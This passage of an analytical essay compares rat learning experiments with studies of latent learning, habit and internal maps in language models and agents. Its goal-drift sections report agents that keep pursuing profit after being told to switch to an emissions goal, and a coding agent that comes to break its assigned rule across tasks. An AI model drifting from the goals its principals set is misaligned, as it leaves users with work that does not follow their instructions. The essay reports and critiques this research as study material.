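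The researchers built two versions. In one, the agent learned by reward from images of 3,072 mazes. In the other, a transformer learned to imitate the best routes through 100 mazes drawn in text characters. Both versions also trained the model to reproduce what it had observed, so it couldn't ignore objects that didn't matter at the time. The agents were still far worse at reaching the five objects than at reaching the trained goals from new starting points. Their scores weren't near zero, as they were on the text tests, but an agent can sometimes reach the right object by wandering.

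This is a better test of a cognitive map than the forced detours in Manhattan, since the agent can't rely on knowing roughly where its trained destinations are. Even after being in a maze thousands of times with an object in view, the agent could not use that object as a destination, whereas rats can do something similar after far less experience.

### Bringing the episode back

The hippocampus seems to help animals with latent learning, though the evidence is mixed. Kimble and Greene (1968) found no latent learning in rats with hippocampal damage, but a later study by Kimble and others found some. The hippocampus also supports episodic memory, the memory of particular events. Lampinen and colleagues reasoned that a model might do better if it could recall the original episode instead of relying on what it had learned from it in training. Recalling an episode puts it back into the context,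 and models use information in context much more flexibly than information learned in training.

They tested this with what they call oracle retrieval. Throughout training, and again before the model answered each test question, a program placed at least one relevant training document in its context, usually with some irrelevant ones. On the reversal and codebook tests, the models now did very well on the questions they had failed before. Two controls support the explanation. Retrieving only irrelevant documents didn't help, and neither did training without retrieval on much larger batches.

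Retrieval helped less on the other tests. The benefit was small on the category test, and in the mazes the agents improved significantly but still scored far below their results on trained goals. Finding a route takes a series of correct moves, whereas a reversal needs only one name. The agents in the text-character mazes also had a lot of help, because the researchers had to choose past routes that passed or led to the target object and began at or near the agent's current position. Some of these routes may already have covered most of the path to the target.

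Retrieval also works only if the model has learned to use what it retrieves. Some reversal training documents stated a fact in both directions, which trains a model to use one statement to predict the other. When the researchers removed these documents but kept retrieval, the score on the missing reversals fell to about 12 percent. That may be no better than copying a retrieved name at random, which would be right 7 to 17 percent of the time if the program retrieves three to seven sentences with two names each. In the codebook test, the score was about 6 percent without documents that combined a definition with an encoded message.

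These results show that the information in an episode is sufficient once the episode is back in context, but not that a model could find the right episode by itself, since the program picked it. Finding it is the hard part for people too, who often remember a useful fact only after they needed it.

### Remembering out loud

A model could also bring a fact into its context by writing it down. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They fine-tuned it on invented facts, showed it examples of searching its memory in writing, and then rewarded it for correct answers. For comparison, they gave the same kind of reward to models that answered without written reasoning.

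Reasoning helped most when the model could reach the answer by combining several facts. If it has learned that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, it can write down both facts and conclude that dogs are warm-blooded. On such questions, it did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. It did about as well on a second set of facts that it had seen only in the fine-tuning, so it had learned a general way to search its memory. An older remedy, adding the missing inferences to the training data, did not improve results on this second set.

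Strict reversals, where no chain of other facts leads to the answer, stayed hard. One question described a fictional free-diver and asked for the name. The model recalled names one after another, along with what each person had done, and compared them with the description, so it only had to recall facts from name to description. With this method, it scored well above the fine-tuned model without reasoning, which failed even with 16 attempts, but well below a model that had the documents in its prompt. Conditions also favored the method, because there were only 120 names and the fine-tuning had included practice in producing them at random.

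*Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that turning on reasoning also helps models recall facts from their weights in general, and that weaker models benefit more. The failures in the 2025 study therefore probably reflect limits on what a model can do in a single step more than gaps in what it has stored. A reasoning model can do part of the retrieval itself, but nobody has yet reported whether one could find its way to an object it had only passed.

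*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tests a different remedy, which changes the training. The researchers hid words in the training sentences and had models fill them in, so that a model sometimes had to predict the first name from the second. On the fictional celebrities, ordinary training gave almost no correct reversals. With this masked training, one model got 86.4 percent right and another 45.0 percent. Both scores fell to zero when the researchers never hid the first name.

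The models, then, learned the reversal because training had already required it, so the knowledge was no longer latent in Tolman's sense. The researchers' measurements of internal activity support this interpretation. A fact and its reverse seemed to be stored separately, and in some comparisons they were as far apart as unrelated facts, although the researchers' simple methods may have missed a link between them. A model can therefore pass a reversal test without having the flexible knowledge the test is meant to reveal.

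### Every answer counts as good

Xiong and colleagues, some of them from the Chinese company Baidu, followed the order of the rat experiments, training models first without reward and then with it. They used versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen with up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were solving math problems and operating computer and phone screens.

In the training method, GRPO, the model normally writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program rewards the correct ones. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, its advantage is about 1.7, and the other three have advantages of about −0.6. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

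In the unrewarded phase, no program checked the answers, and the researchers set every advantage to 1. The model then maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(r_{i,t},\,1+\varepsilon\big)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group and $|o_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ is the new probability of token $t$ divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Capping this ratio at $1+\varepsilon$ limits the credit for raising a token's probability. The last term penalizes drift from a reference model.

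Setting the advantage to 1 differs from leaving out the reward. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, each one equals the average, so the advantages are all zero and the group gives no gradient for the model to learn from, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of this kind of training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) confirmed this with a run in which every answer earned zero and accuracy didn't change. With an advantage of 1, the model is trained as if every answer were better than average, which would be like feeding a rat in every dead end of a maze.

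Oddly, even this should do very little. Answers that the model writes often get reinforced often, and rare ones rarely. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so if all answers have equal weight, the pushes cancel out on average. The factor $1/|o_i|$ breaks the balance. Write $\pi(o)$ for the probability of an answer $o$ and $\nabla$ for the direction of change in the weights. The average direction of the first update is then

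$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|o|}\nabla\log\pi(o)\Big]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|o|}\Big]$$

which is the same direction as if the researchers had rewarded each answer by one divided by its length. As written, the "unrewarded" objective contains a mild reward for being brief. That could easily raise a math score if a model tends to ramble on until it hits the length limit, and comparing the length of its answers before and after would be a simple check.

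### From 23 to 64 percent

The table shows the average score on six sets of math problems, in percent.

| Model | Start | After the unrewarded phase | Reward throughout | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
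| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Every model improved before it received any reward. After the rewarded phase, each scored 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than the same model trained with reward throughout. The most striking result was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 23.0 to 64.4 without any reward.

However, that starting score is implausibly low. The 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 45.6 on the same problems, almost twice the larger model's score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own report, gives the 8B model a score of 84.5 when it sees eight worked examples first, and in the online discussion *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, a Meta employee attributes this figure to the same version that Xiong and colleagues used. The 8B model's starting score on MATH-500 is also implausibly low. It scored 36.8 before any training in Shao and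 colleagues' tests. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, it started at 18.6 and reached 26.8 after the unrewarded phase, still ten points below its starting score in the other study.

Most of the 41-point jump therefore probably came from recovering ability that the model already had but the prompt or the grading had hidden. The Qwen models started at 68.7, 84.9 and 91.6 percent on GSM8K, which left less to recover, and the unrewarded phase changed their scores by less than one point each.

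The advantage after reward has a different weakness. Xiong and colleagues report the best average score that each run reached, which favors runs whose scores fluctuate upward. The untrained model has only one score, so it can't benefit in this way. Two of the six problem sets are also small but count as much in the average as the large ones. Judging by the size of the steps in their scores, AIME24 has 30 problems and AMC23 has 40. The biggest advantage, 3.1 points for the smallest Qwen, comes mostly from these two sets, where the model solved three more problems in one and two more in the other. The 3B Llama finished 0.4 points ahead although it did worse on three of the four larger sets.

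The two-phase models may also have trained for longer. The paper lists 500 steps for each kind of math training. If both phases ran in full, the models with an unrewarded phase had twice as many updates as the models they narrowly beat, and twice as many chances for a high score.

The results on screen tasks are harder to dismiss. In one test with phone apps, the smaller of two Qwen models chose the right type of action 38.3 percent of the time at first and 67.3 percent after the unrewarded phase, compared with 54.7 percent after training with reward throughout. The larger model went from 55.7 to 57.7 percent in that test and got slightly worse in several others. An action counts only if it exactly matches one of a few allowed names, so the smaller model might have learned to use those names more consistently. Still, the result shows that training can change behavior a lot without anyone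 checking the answers.

### Why training without correct rewards can work

Xiong and colleagues suggest that models use the unrewarded phase to organize what they know, free from the bias that rewards introduce. They support this with a theorem that the phase can't make a model worse on average. The theorem gives the ideal result of an update as

$$\pi^{*}=\min\big((1+\varepsilon)\,\pi_{\text{old}},\;\tau\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

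where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the current model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\tau$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reference model is normally the model as it was before training. In that case the two are identical at the first update, $\tau$ equals 1, and the formula returns the original model. "No worse than before" is then true because nothing has happened. The proof treats the length factor as a constant that doesn't matter, though it differs from answer to answer and is the one thing that would push the model in some direction on average.

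For later updates, when the two models differ, the theorem also assumes that the more useful a token is, the more the current model favors it compared with the reference model. In effect, this assumes the model's preferences are already shifting toward better answers. If so, strengthening them will help, but the experiment was supposed to test whether they are shifting that way.

Other work on training without correct rewards offers better explanations. Shao and colleagues rewarded answers at random and still raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points. Rewarding only certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Before this training, the model already wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code, and those answers were correct far more often than the rest. Shao and colleagues traced much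 of the gain to this use of code, which random rewards raised to over 90 percent of answers. Making the model begin its answers with a statement that it would use Python added 15 points without any training.

In this account, training strengthens an existing habit, and the score rises if the habit is a good one. In the revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this strengthening to the cap on how far probabilities can move, which they found favors answers that were already likely. The mechanism can't be quite the same in the study by Xiong and colleagues, because random rewards push some answers down and an advantage of 1 pushes none down. Spurious rewards also mostly failed to help Llama models, which gained the most from the unrewarded phase. The difference in starting scores could explain this, as Shao and colleagues' Llama had less lost performance to recover.

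*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen's training data included the test problems and that random rewards help it retrieve the memorized answers. On freshly generated ten-step calculations, which it can't have memorized, random rewards brought no meaningful improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the models and also finds that training with random rewards switches on memory-based shortcuts. In the experiments in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), however, random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

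The simplest explanation is that models learn how to present an answer. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on this kind of training, including *Spurious Rewards*, against official or standardized scores for the same models. Most of the papers underreported the models' scores before training, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the original did when tested properly. Better prompts, suitable settings and a grader that could parse the answers would have produced much of the improvement without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu did not examine the study by Xiong and colleagues, but the Llama scores fit this explanation well.

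These explanations can all be partly right, and none requires a model to learn anything about its environment. To tell them apart, an experimenter could start from a prompt and a grader that bring out the model's full ability, use new problems, and fix the length of training in advance. If the unrewarded phase still helped, Xiong and colleagues would have a real effect to explain.

### Which study is closer to the rats

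The models in the first study failed to use facts they had demonstrably stored, and the models in the second improved without anyone telling them which answers were right. The results are compatible because using old information for a new task is quite different from practicing a task on one's own answers. Xiong and colleagues trained their models on math problems and tested them on more math problems.

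Tolman based his case for latent learning on the rats' steep improvement after a single meal, and their slight improvement before it weakened that case. Xiong and colleagues, however, treat improvement before reward as the main evidence for latent learning. After reward, they report a slightly higher peak, which does not measure how quickly the model learned. To match the rats' improvement on day 12, a model's learning curve would have to rise much faster once rewards begin than the curve of a model rewarded from the start.

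A score can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to a map. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained small networks to steer simple machines whose internal state was hidden from them, and measured separately how much reward they earned and whether their activity reflected the hidden state. The two usually went together, but not always. In one task, a network learned little about the state from reward alone. It learned much more when a tenth of the symbols it saw revealed the state, and more still when it also had to predict those symbols. That last gain came from prediction rather than reward, so it is closer to Tolman's idea than anything a math score can show.

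Lampinen and colleagues' experiments share the essential feature of the rat experiments, that something useless during training becomes useful at the test. Their controls also show that the information was there. But their agents pursued goals throughout training, so the other objects were distractions from a task, whereas an unrewarded rat had no competing task. This may make the test harder than Tolman's.

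Neither study measured how many rewards a model needs once information it learned earlier becomes useful. An experimenter could fine-tune a general model on plain descriptions of a building, with no questions about where anything is, and then reward it for finding one object. If it needed far fewer rewarded attempts than a model fine-tuned on descriptions of a different building, and could find objects it had never been rewarded for finding, it would have shown latent learning, as the rats did.

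## Outcome devaluation

In outcome devaluation, the experimenter spoils the reward that an action used to earn, which makes the action useless. Psychologists treat this as the standard test for habit. Nobody appears to have published a study that runs the whole procedure on a language model, although some experiments come close and a detailed design for such a study appeared in November 2026.

### Why the procedure has so many steps

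Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for a pellet worth 1. A model-free rat has stored a value of 1 for pressing, while a model-based rat has stored that pressing produces a pellet and how much a pellet is worth. The experimenter then pairs pellets with nausea, which lowers their value to −3.

The devaluation has to happen away from the lever. If the rat pressed, ate and fell ill, the stored value of pressing would drop, and both the model-free and the model-based rat would stop. When the rat eats the pellets in its home cage, it isn't pressing anything, so the model-free value of pressing stays at 1. The model-based rat recalculates the value and gets −3.

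The test then runs without pellets, so the rat can't learn from eating a devalued one. Even so, unrewarded presses gradually lower the model-free value of pressing, so any rat will eventually slow down. Experimenters therefore compare pressing for the devalued reward with pressing for one that wasn't devalued, and the earliest presses are the most informative.

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for pellets after they have been paired with nausea has not necessarily formed a habit. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that a change in an outcome's worth should affect a trained action only if the agent knows that the action produces the outcome and judges the outcome by its current needs. The rat may have forgotten what the lever does, or the nausea may not have made the pellets less appealing. Experimenters check whether the rat still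 wants the pellets by offering them for free. With people, they can also ask whether the participants remember what the action produces.

The length of training also affects the result. Rats tend to keep pressing a lever for a devalued reward after very long training, and much of the theory of habit rests on this finding.

### Coins for a language model

A habit in a language model would have to be stored in its weights. A long context can also make a model repeat itself, but this effect disappears when the text is removed from the context.

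In a full test, researchers might use reward to train a model to answer "left" when it sees a square, which earns a green coin, and "right" when it sees a circle, which earns a blue one. The model can also pass, and answering costs a small fee. It receives a reward only when it hands in its coins later in the episode. Researchers need the coins as a visible outcome to devalue, because the reward itself is a number that the training program uses to adjust the weights and that the model never sees.

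To devalue the green coins, the researchers start new episodes in which the model already holds one, and they give no reward when it hands the coin in. They then freeze the weights, open a new conversation and show the model a square. If the model plans, it should pass on the square. The researchers can repeat this first choice thousands of times in separate conversations without teaching the model anything, whereas a rat can make its first unrewarded press only once.

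The easier method is to state in the prompt that green coins are now worthless. Experiments on people often do this, but with a language model it may test little more than instruction-following, because developers train these models to act on the instructions in a prompt. If the prompt also explains that "left" earns green coins, the announcement amounts to an order not to answer "left". If the model has to recall that link from training, a correct choice shows that it can combine a stored fact with a new one. But the announcement may also have led the model to reason about outcomes when it would otherwise have answered from habit. De Wit and colleagues have a similar concern about people, for whom an abstract instruction may encourage deliberate choice and so hide a habit. An indirect statement, such as "the only shop that accepted green coins has closed", would at least sound less like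 an order.

If the model carries on after being told that the outcome is worthless, the result is also ambiguous, because the model may never have been working for that outcome. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven models pairs of prompts for essays, translations and other writing tasks. The prompts in each pair differed only in what success would bring about, such as which lives it would save. Judges who could not see the promised outcome compared the two pieces of work. The study reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behavior.

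### Agents that have to change goals

The best-known related experiments are on goal drift, an agent's tendency to stray from its assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini manage a simulated stock portfolio. In the goal-switching version, the prompt set low carbon emissions as the final goal but told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. The agent had to notice when the fund reached that size and switch to the emissions goal. The researchers then measured drift over ten more trading quarters.

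Two scores measure the agent's drift. Drift through action is the drop in the share of available money that the agent puts into low-emission stocks, compared with a run that had this goal from the start. If the share falls from 80 percent in that run to 60 percent, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction measures how much of the old, profitable portfolio the agent fails to sell.

All the models drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift through action in all 240 runs and showed only slight drift through inaction, even after 64 quarters (over 90,000 tokens). Inaction scores were consistently higher than action scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought the right stocks after the switch but held on to more of the wrong ones after longer profit phases. This doesn't look much like habit, since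 an agent with a habit of buying profitable stocks should keep buying them.

Arike and colleagues also tested what causes the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, drift fell sharply in most cases, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies and tool results with random sentences, drift rose with the number of random replies. They attribute drift mainly to agents matching patterns in their context, but call this evidence only suggestive. An agent that copies the random sentences can't call its trading tools, so it gets the worst possible score. The result shows that agents tend to continue a transcript in the same manner, even when it contains no earlier goal.

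This test differs considerably from outcome devaluation. The researchers did not train the agents to buy profitable stocks, and profit kept its value throughout. They only instructed the agents to stop pursuing it. The agents also received updates during the test, and a late switch could mean that an agent had failed to check the size of the fund.

The follow-up *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models barely drifted under pressure from news and emails, but several did when they took over a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash went further in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 reliably recovered. A model can't have formed a habit from another model's actions, so this part of the effect must come from the text. Some of the drift was also a misunderstanding, since GPT-5-mini kept to its goal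 consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

Their goal-reversal test is closer to devaluation. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to demand low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could reason first. A habit that deliberation can override would produce this contrast. But the researchers edited the instructions at the top of the transcript without announcing the change, so the record of the agent's first 15 steps contradicted its instructions. Some models may have relied more on that record than on the instructions to infer what the user wanted.

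Agents can also drift away from behavior they have repeated. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule to follow through 12 tasks, while comments in the code argued against it. When the rule favored speed over security, GPT-5 mini never broke it at the start but broke it in every run by the ninth task. It rarely broke the opposite rule. Habit can't explain the rise in violations, because repetition should have made the rule easier to follow with every task. More likely, the agent already favored security and the comments swayed it.

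### Longer training and the wrong drawer

The closest evidence on weights comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They fine-tuned seven open models on recorded runs of household tasks, science experiments and online shopping, all in text. For the test, they took a moment from a recorded run and replaced only the task in the prompt, choosing a new task that made the recorded next action wrong. They counted how often a model still took the recorded action at several points during training.

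In household tasks, Llama 3.1 8B took the old action 2.6 percent of the time before fine-tuning, 11.1 percent after 20 training steps and 42.9 percent after 800. Ministral 8B reached 55.0 percent. The rate rose between step 20 and step 800 in 20 of the 21 model-environment combinations. The exception was Qwen3-4B on shopping, but its rate there rose from 10.0 to 34.8 percent when it was trained with reward instead of examples.

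One Qwen3-8B model, trained on examples that restate the task before acting, correctly wrote that it had to put two cellphones in the safe but then put the phone it was holding in the drawer. This resembles a person who knows the plan but makes the usual move out of habit.

The trend resembles that of the overtrained rats, but part of it may reflect growing skill. If a model ignores its task equally often throughout training but gets better at choosing the action that the situation suggests, it will take the old action more often without becoming less sensitive to the task. The scoring may also lower the rate early in training, because an answer the program can't read counts as not repeating the old action, and untrained models may produce more of those. To correct for both problems, one could compare each rate with how often the same model takes the action when the original task still calls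 for it, as experimenters do with a reward that has not been devalued.

Models can also infer what to do from the situation. Liu and colleagues replaced the task with "xxxx" and let models ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 99.7 percent of its answers when the household situation suggested a next step, compared with 28.9 percent when the next step was open. Acting on a cue without a stated goal resembles habit, but it is also reasonable to guess that someone who has picked up a book and walked to a shelf wants the book on the shelf.

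Training can make small models less responsive to a change of task, and the effect seems to grow with more training. However, the study changed the goal through instructions and did not devalue any outcome. It can't show whether the models had stopped representing what their actions achieve or had only stopped reading the task carefully. The models' attention to the words of the task fell during training, which fits the second explanation.

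### A design for the whole test

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a devaluation experiment that could separate two theories of why people with compulsions repeat actions despite unwanted consequences. One is weak goal-directed control, meaning that they don't keep a good record of which action leads to which outcome. The other is excess habit, in which a cue triggers the action so strongly that the record makes no difference.

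The researchers would train one copy of a language-model agent briefly and an identical copy at length, rewarding certain responses to certain cues. They would then devalue an outcome, either by telling the agent or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without comment. The second method needs care. If the agent still had to perform the old response in that phase, training would weaken the response directly, and even a pure habit would fade. After testing the agent without feedback, they would ask it which response earns which outcome. Finally, they would silence the pathway inside the network that links the cue to the response, and test it again. For an agent that keeps responding to a worthless outcome, the two theories predict:

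| Theory | Effect of training length | Knowledge of outcomes | After silencing the cue-to-response pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Ignores devaluation after brief and long training alike | Impaired | Still ignores devaluation |
| Excess habit | Ignores devaluation only after long training | Intact | Responds to devaluation |

Silencing is easiest to follow in an agent whose two systems are separate by design. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, built one to imitate everyday human behavior. It scores each action $a$ as

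$$U(a)=w_G\,Q(a)+w_H\,H(a)$$

where $Q$ is how well the action's predicted outcome serves the current goal, $H$ is the strength of the habit, and the two weights add up to 1. Let $w_G$ be 0.6 and $w_H$ be 0.4, and let the sensible alternative have a $Q$ of 0.5 and no habit behind it, for a score of 0.30.

With excess habit, the agent correctly assigns the now worthless old action a $Q$ of 0, but a habit strength of 0.9 raises the action's score to 0.36, so the agent still chooses it. Silencing the habit reduces that score to 0, and the agent switches to the alternative. With weak goal-directed control, the agent fails to track what the old action now earns and still gives it a $Q$ of 0.8. With a habit strength of only 0.1, the action scores 0.52. Silencing the habit lowers the score to 0.48, and the agent still chooses the old action.

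Bao and colleagues wrote the habits into a list, drawing on 571 everyday examples from research, so their agent can't show whether long training creates habits. It could show whether the test detects a habit known to be there. In an ordinary language model, the two systems may not be separable. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that the representations in current networks are entangled and that the silencing test requires separable parts. They would rely on that test most, partly because a model may have learned the behavioral pattern of habit from text. They also propose controls for this problem, which are discussed later.

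Some results would fit neither row. Long fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model forget other things, possibly including what each response earns. The model would then ignore devaluation only after long training, as excess habit predicts, but its knowledge would be impaired, as the other theory predicts. Testing its knowledge throughout training would show whether the forgetting came before or after the model began to ignore devaluation.

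### Five attempts to create a habit

The human evidence is less clear-cut than the table. In 2011, Gillan and colleagues trained patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder and healthy volunteers to give rewarded responses. Both groups learned equally well, but after being told that some outcomes were now worthless, the patients kept responding for them more often than the volunteers did. The patients also knew less about which response had earned which outcome, which suggests weak goal-directed control. In another experiment by Gillan's group, people learned to avoid shocks. Patients did as well as volunteers after three trials per signal but worse after thirty more, which looks more like excess habit.

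If habits grow with practice, long training should make healthy people ignore devaluation too. De Wit and colleagues tried to show this in five experiments and failed each time. In one, 74 students pressed pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists, after either 2 or 33 training trials per signal. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist. Responses to that side's signal fell by 74 percentage points on average, compared with 2 for the side still connected, and longer training made no significant difference. In a task with coins, 43 people responded to devalued coins about as often after 160 repetitions as after 32.

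The last two experiments repeated a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, which used snacks as rewards and was the only published study that had found the effect in people. In the New York version, one group pressed a key about 1,900 times on average and another about 8,600 times over three days. After eating their fill of one snack, both groups pressed less for it, to a similar degree.

De Wit and colleagues see these failures as support for the view that compulsive patients have weak goal-directed control. That inference seems reasonable but indirect. Tasks that can't detect the effect of practice in healthy people may also miss habits in patients, and a few days of key presses is little practice compared with years of repeating an everyday action. For language models, a null result after long training would be weak evidence against habits until the same task had detected a habit in a system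 known to have one. Researchers can at least train a model for as long as they like and test copies saved at every stage.

### A planner that fails the test

The most serious problem with devaluation tests is that an agent can plan every choice and still fail them. In *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023) simulated an agent that had no habits and always chose by looking ahead. Unlike an ordinary planner, it sorted its experiences into contexts, each with its own model of what leads to what, and opened a new context when events were too surprising to fit an existing one.

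After learning that pellets now caused illness, the agent stopped pressing the lever if it had trained for 30 trials but kept pressing if it had trained for 60. The longer history of good pellets made the illness more surprising, so the agent was more likely to assign it to a new context. When the lever reappeared, the situation resembled training, and the agent planned with its old model, in which pellets were still good.

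The free-food check didn't detect this. The agent refused a pellet offered without the lever because that situation resembled the context in which it had become ill. Bouton and colleagues have found the same combination in rats that fell ill in a different place from where they had learned to press. Garrett and colleagues point out that this explanation works less well when experimenters devalue food by letting the animal eat its fill, since being full should itself affect which context the animal thinks it is in.

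A language model could easily fail in this way. If researchers train it to earn green coins in one format and devalue the coins in another, it may learn that they are worthless only in texts that resemble the second format. Asking the model whether green coins are worth anything would not rule this out, just as offering a free pellet did not. Announcing the change in the test prompt would rule it out, because the announcement and the choice would share a context, but it would bring back the problem of instruction-following. A better control would devalue the coins by experience in two groups of identical copies of the model, using the training format for one group and a new format for the other. If only the second group kept earning green coins, the way the model generalized what it learned about the coins would explain the failure without assuming a habit.

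## Checking behavior against internal representations

Schulz and Scheuber's proposed devaluation test would observe a model's choices and also silence a pathway inside it. Three studies of maps and routes have already compared models' behavior with their internal activity. They use two easily confused methods: decoding, which identifies what information the activity contains, and causal intervention, which changes the activity to test whether the model then behaves differently.

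### Information the model has but may not use

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each layer for every token it reads. Researchers can record these states and train a probe, a much simpler program, to predict something from them, such as a position in a maze. If the probe works on texts it was not trained on, the states contain that information, though the model may not use it.

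In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a network that counts objects in pictures. They found that a probe's accuracy in decoding the count from an internal state did not reliably indicate whether that state affected the network's answer. In the last layers, a probe could decode the total count from the state of a single object with over 90 percent accuracy, but replacing that state with one from a picture with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, but the same replacement changed the answer.

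Probes can rely on features that have little effect on a network's behavior. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that removing the directions probes relied on from the activity of a puzzle-solving recurrent network affected its behavior on mazes about as little as removing random directions. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed features from a language model that a truthfulness probe relied on but that had little influence on the model's answers. This flipped 6 percent of its true-or-false answers, compared with 13 to 27 percent for features that mattered to both the probe and the model.

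Causal interventions can mislead too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common methods often push a network's activity outside its normal range. They also constructed examples in which this activates a usually dormant pathway and produces the behavior the researchers hoped to see. An intervention is therefore more convincing when it produces a specific new behavior that researchers predicted than when it only makes the model fail.

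### Three small models in a 4-by-4 grid

Beckmann and colleagues' work on taxi routes suggested that a model trained on random routes forms a better map than one trained on efficient routes. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, made this comparison in a simpler world. They trained three copies of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on walks through 4-by-4 grids. Each text gives the squares random two-letter names and lists the moves between them, such as going east from "ab" to "cd". The names change with every text, so a model has to learn how grids work in general and apply this to the walk in its context, because it can't store any particular grid in its weights.

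| | Foraging model | Shortest-path model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Continue a random walk | Read a walk that visits every square once, then write the shortest path between two squares | Same as the shortest-path model, then the same task with random walks of 10 to 50 steps |
| Accuracy on familiar tasks | Over 96% with more than 30 steps of context | 100% | Over 97% |
| Accuracy on 5-by-5 grids | 98.3% of next steps | 3.6% of paths from edge to edge | 78% of paths from edge to edge |

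A linear probe could recover a map from the foraging model, predicting each square's coordinates by multiplying the hidden state by fixed weights and adding a constant. The probe's $R^2$, which would be 1 for a perfect fit, rose from 0.15 at layer 1 to 0.93 at layer 8. The directions for the two coordinates were almost perpendicular. In the last two of its twelve layers, the model instead grouped squares by which moves they allow, much like the Othello boards that Vafa and colleagues studied.

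The internal states of the other two models looked less like maps. In the shortest-path model, squares that mirror each other across the middle of the grid had nearly identical states. The hybrid model's states formed a noisy grid that later collapsed into columns. But these descriptions come from plots of the directions in which the states vary most, which would not show a map in less prominent directions. Baumgartner and colleagues report the coordinate probe only for the foraging model.

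The researchers used the causal test to find the layer at which each model stops depending on the list of moves. If a walk goes north, west, south and east, it ends where it began, and the foraging model has to combine all four moves to name the final square. The researchers zeroed the hidden states of every direction word except the last at the input to one layer, and left the square names intact. For loops of 4 to 12 moves, the model almost always failed when they did this in the early layers, but it was always right when they did it at layer 8 or later. By layer 8, the remaining states must have contained the combined result of the earlier moves.

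For the shortest-path and hybrid models, accuracy recovered only gradually as the researchers moved the erasure to later layers. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these models follow a procedure tied to the path taken, repeatedly using the moves instead of a finished map. The hybrid model's second round of training made it much more flexible but did not change its dependence on the moves.

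The evidence for a map in the foraging model is good but incomplete. The probe and the erasure both point to layer 8, but nobody edited the coordinates to test whether the model would then act as if it were on another square. Beckmann and colleagues ran the equivalent test on the taxi model. Baumgartner and colleagues made one similar edit, but for single moves rather than positions. When they copied the first layer's output for a direction word from one text into another, the model moved in the copied direction from its own current square in 97.4 percent of trials. This shows that the model uses an abstract signal for direction, which it would need for a map but could also have without a map.

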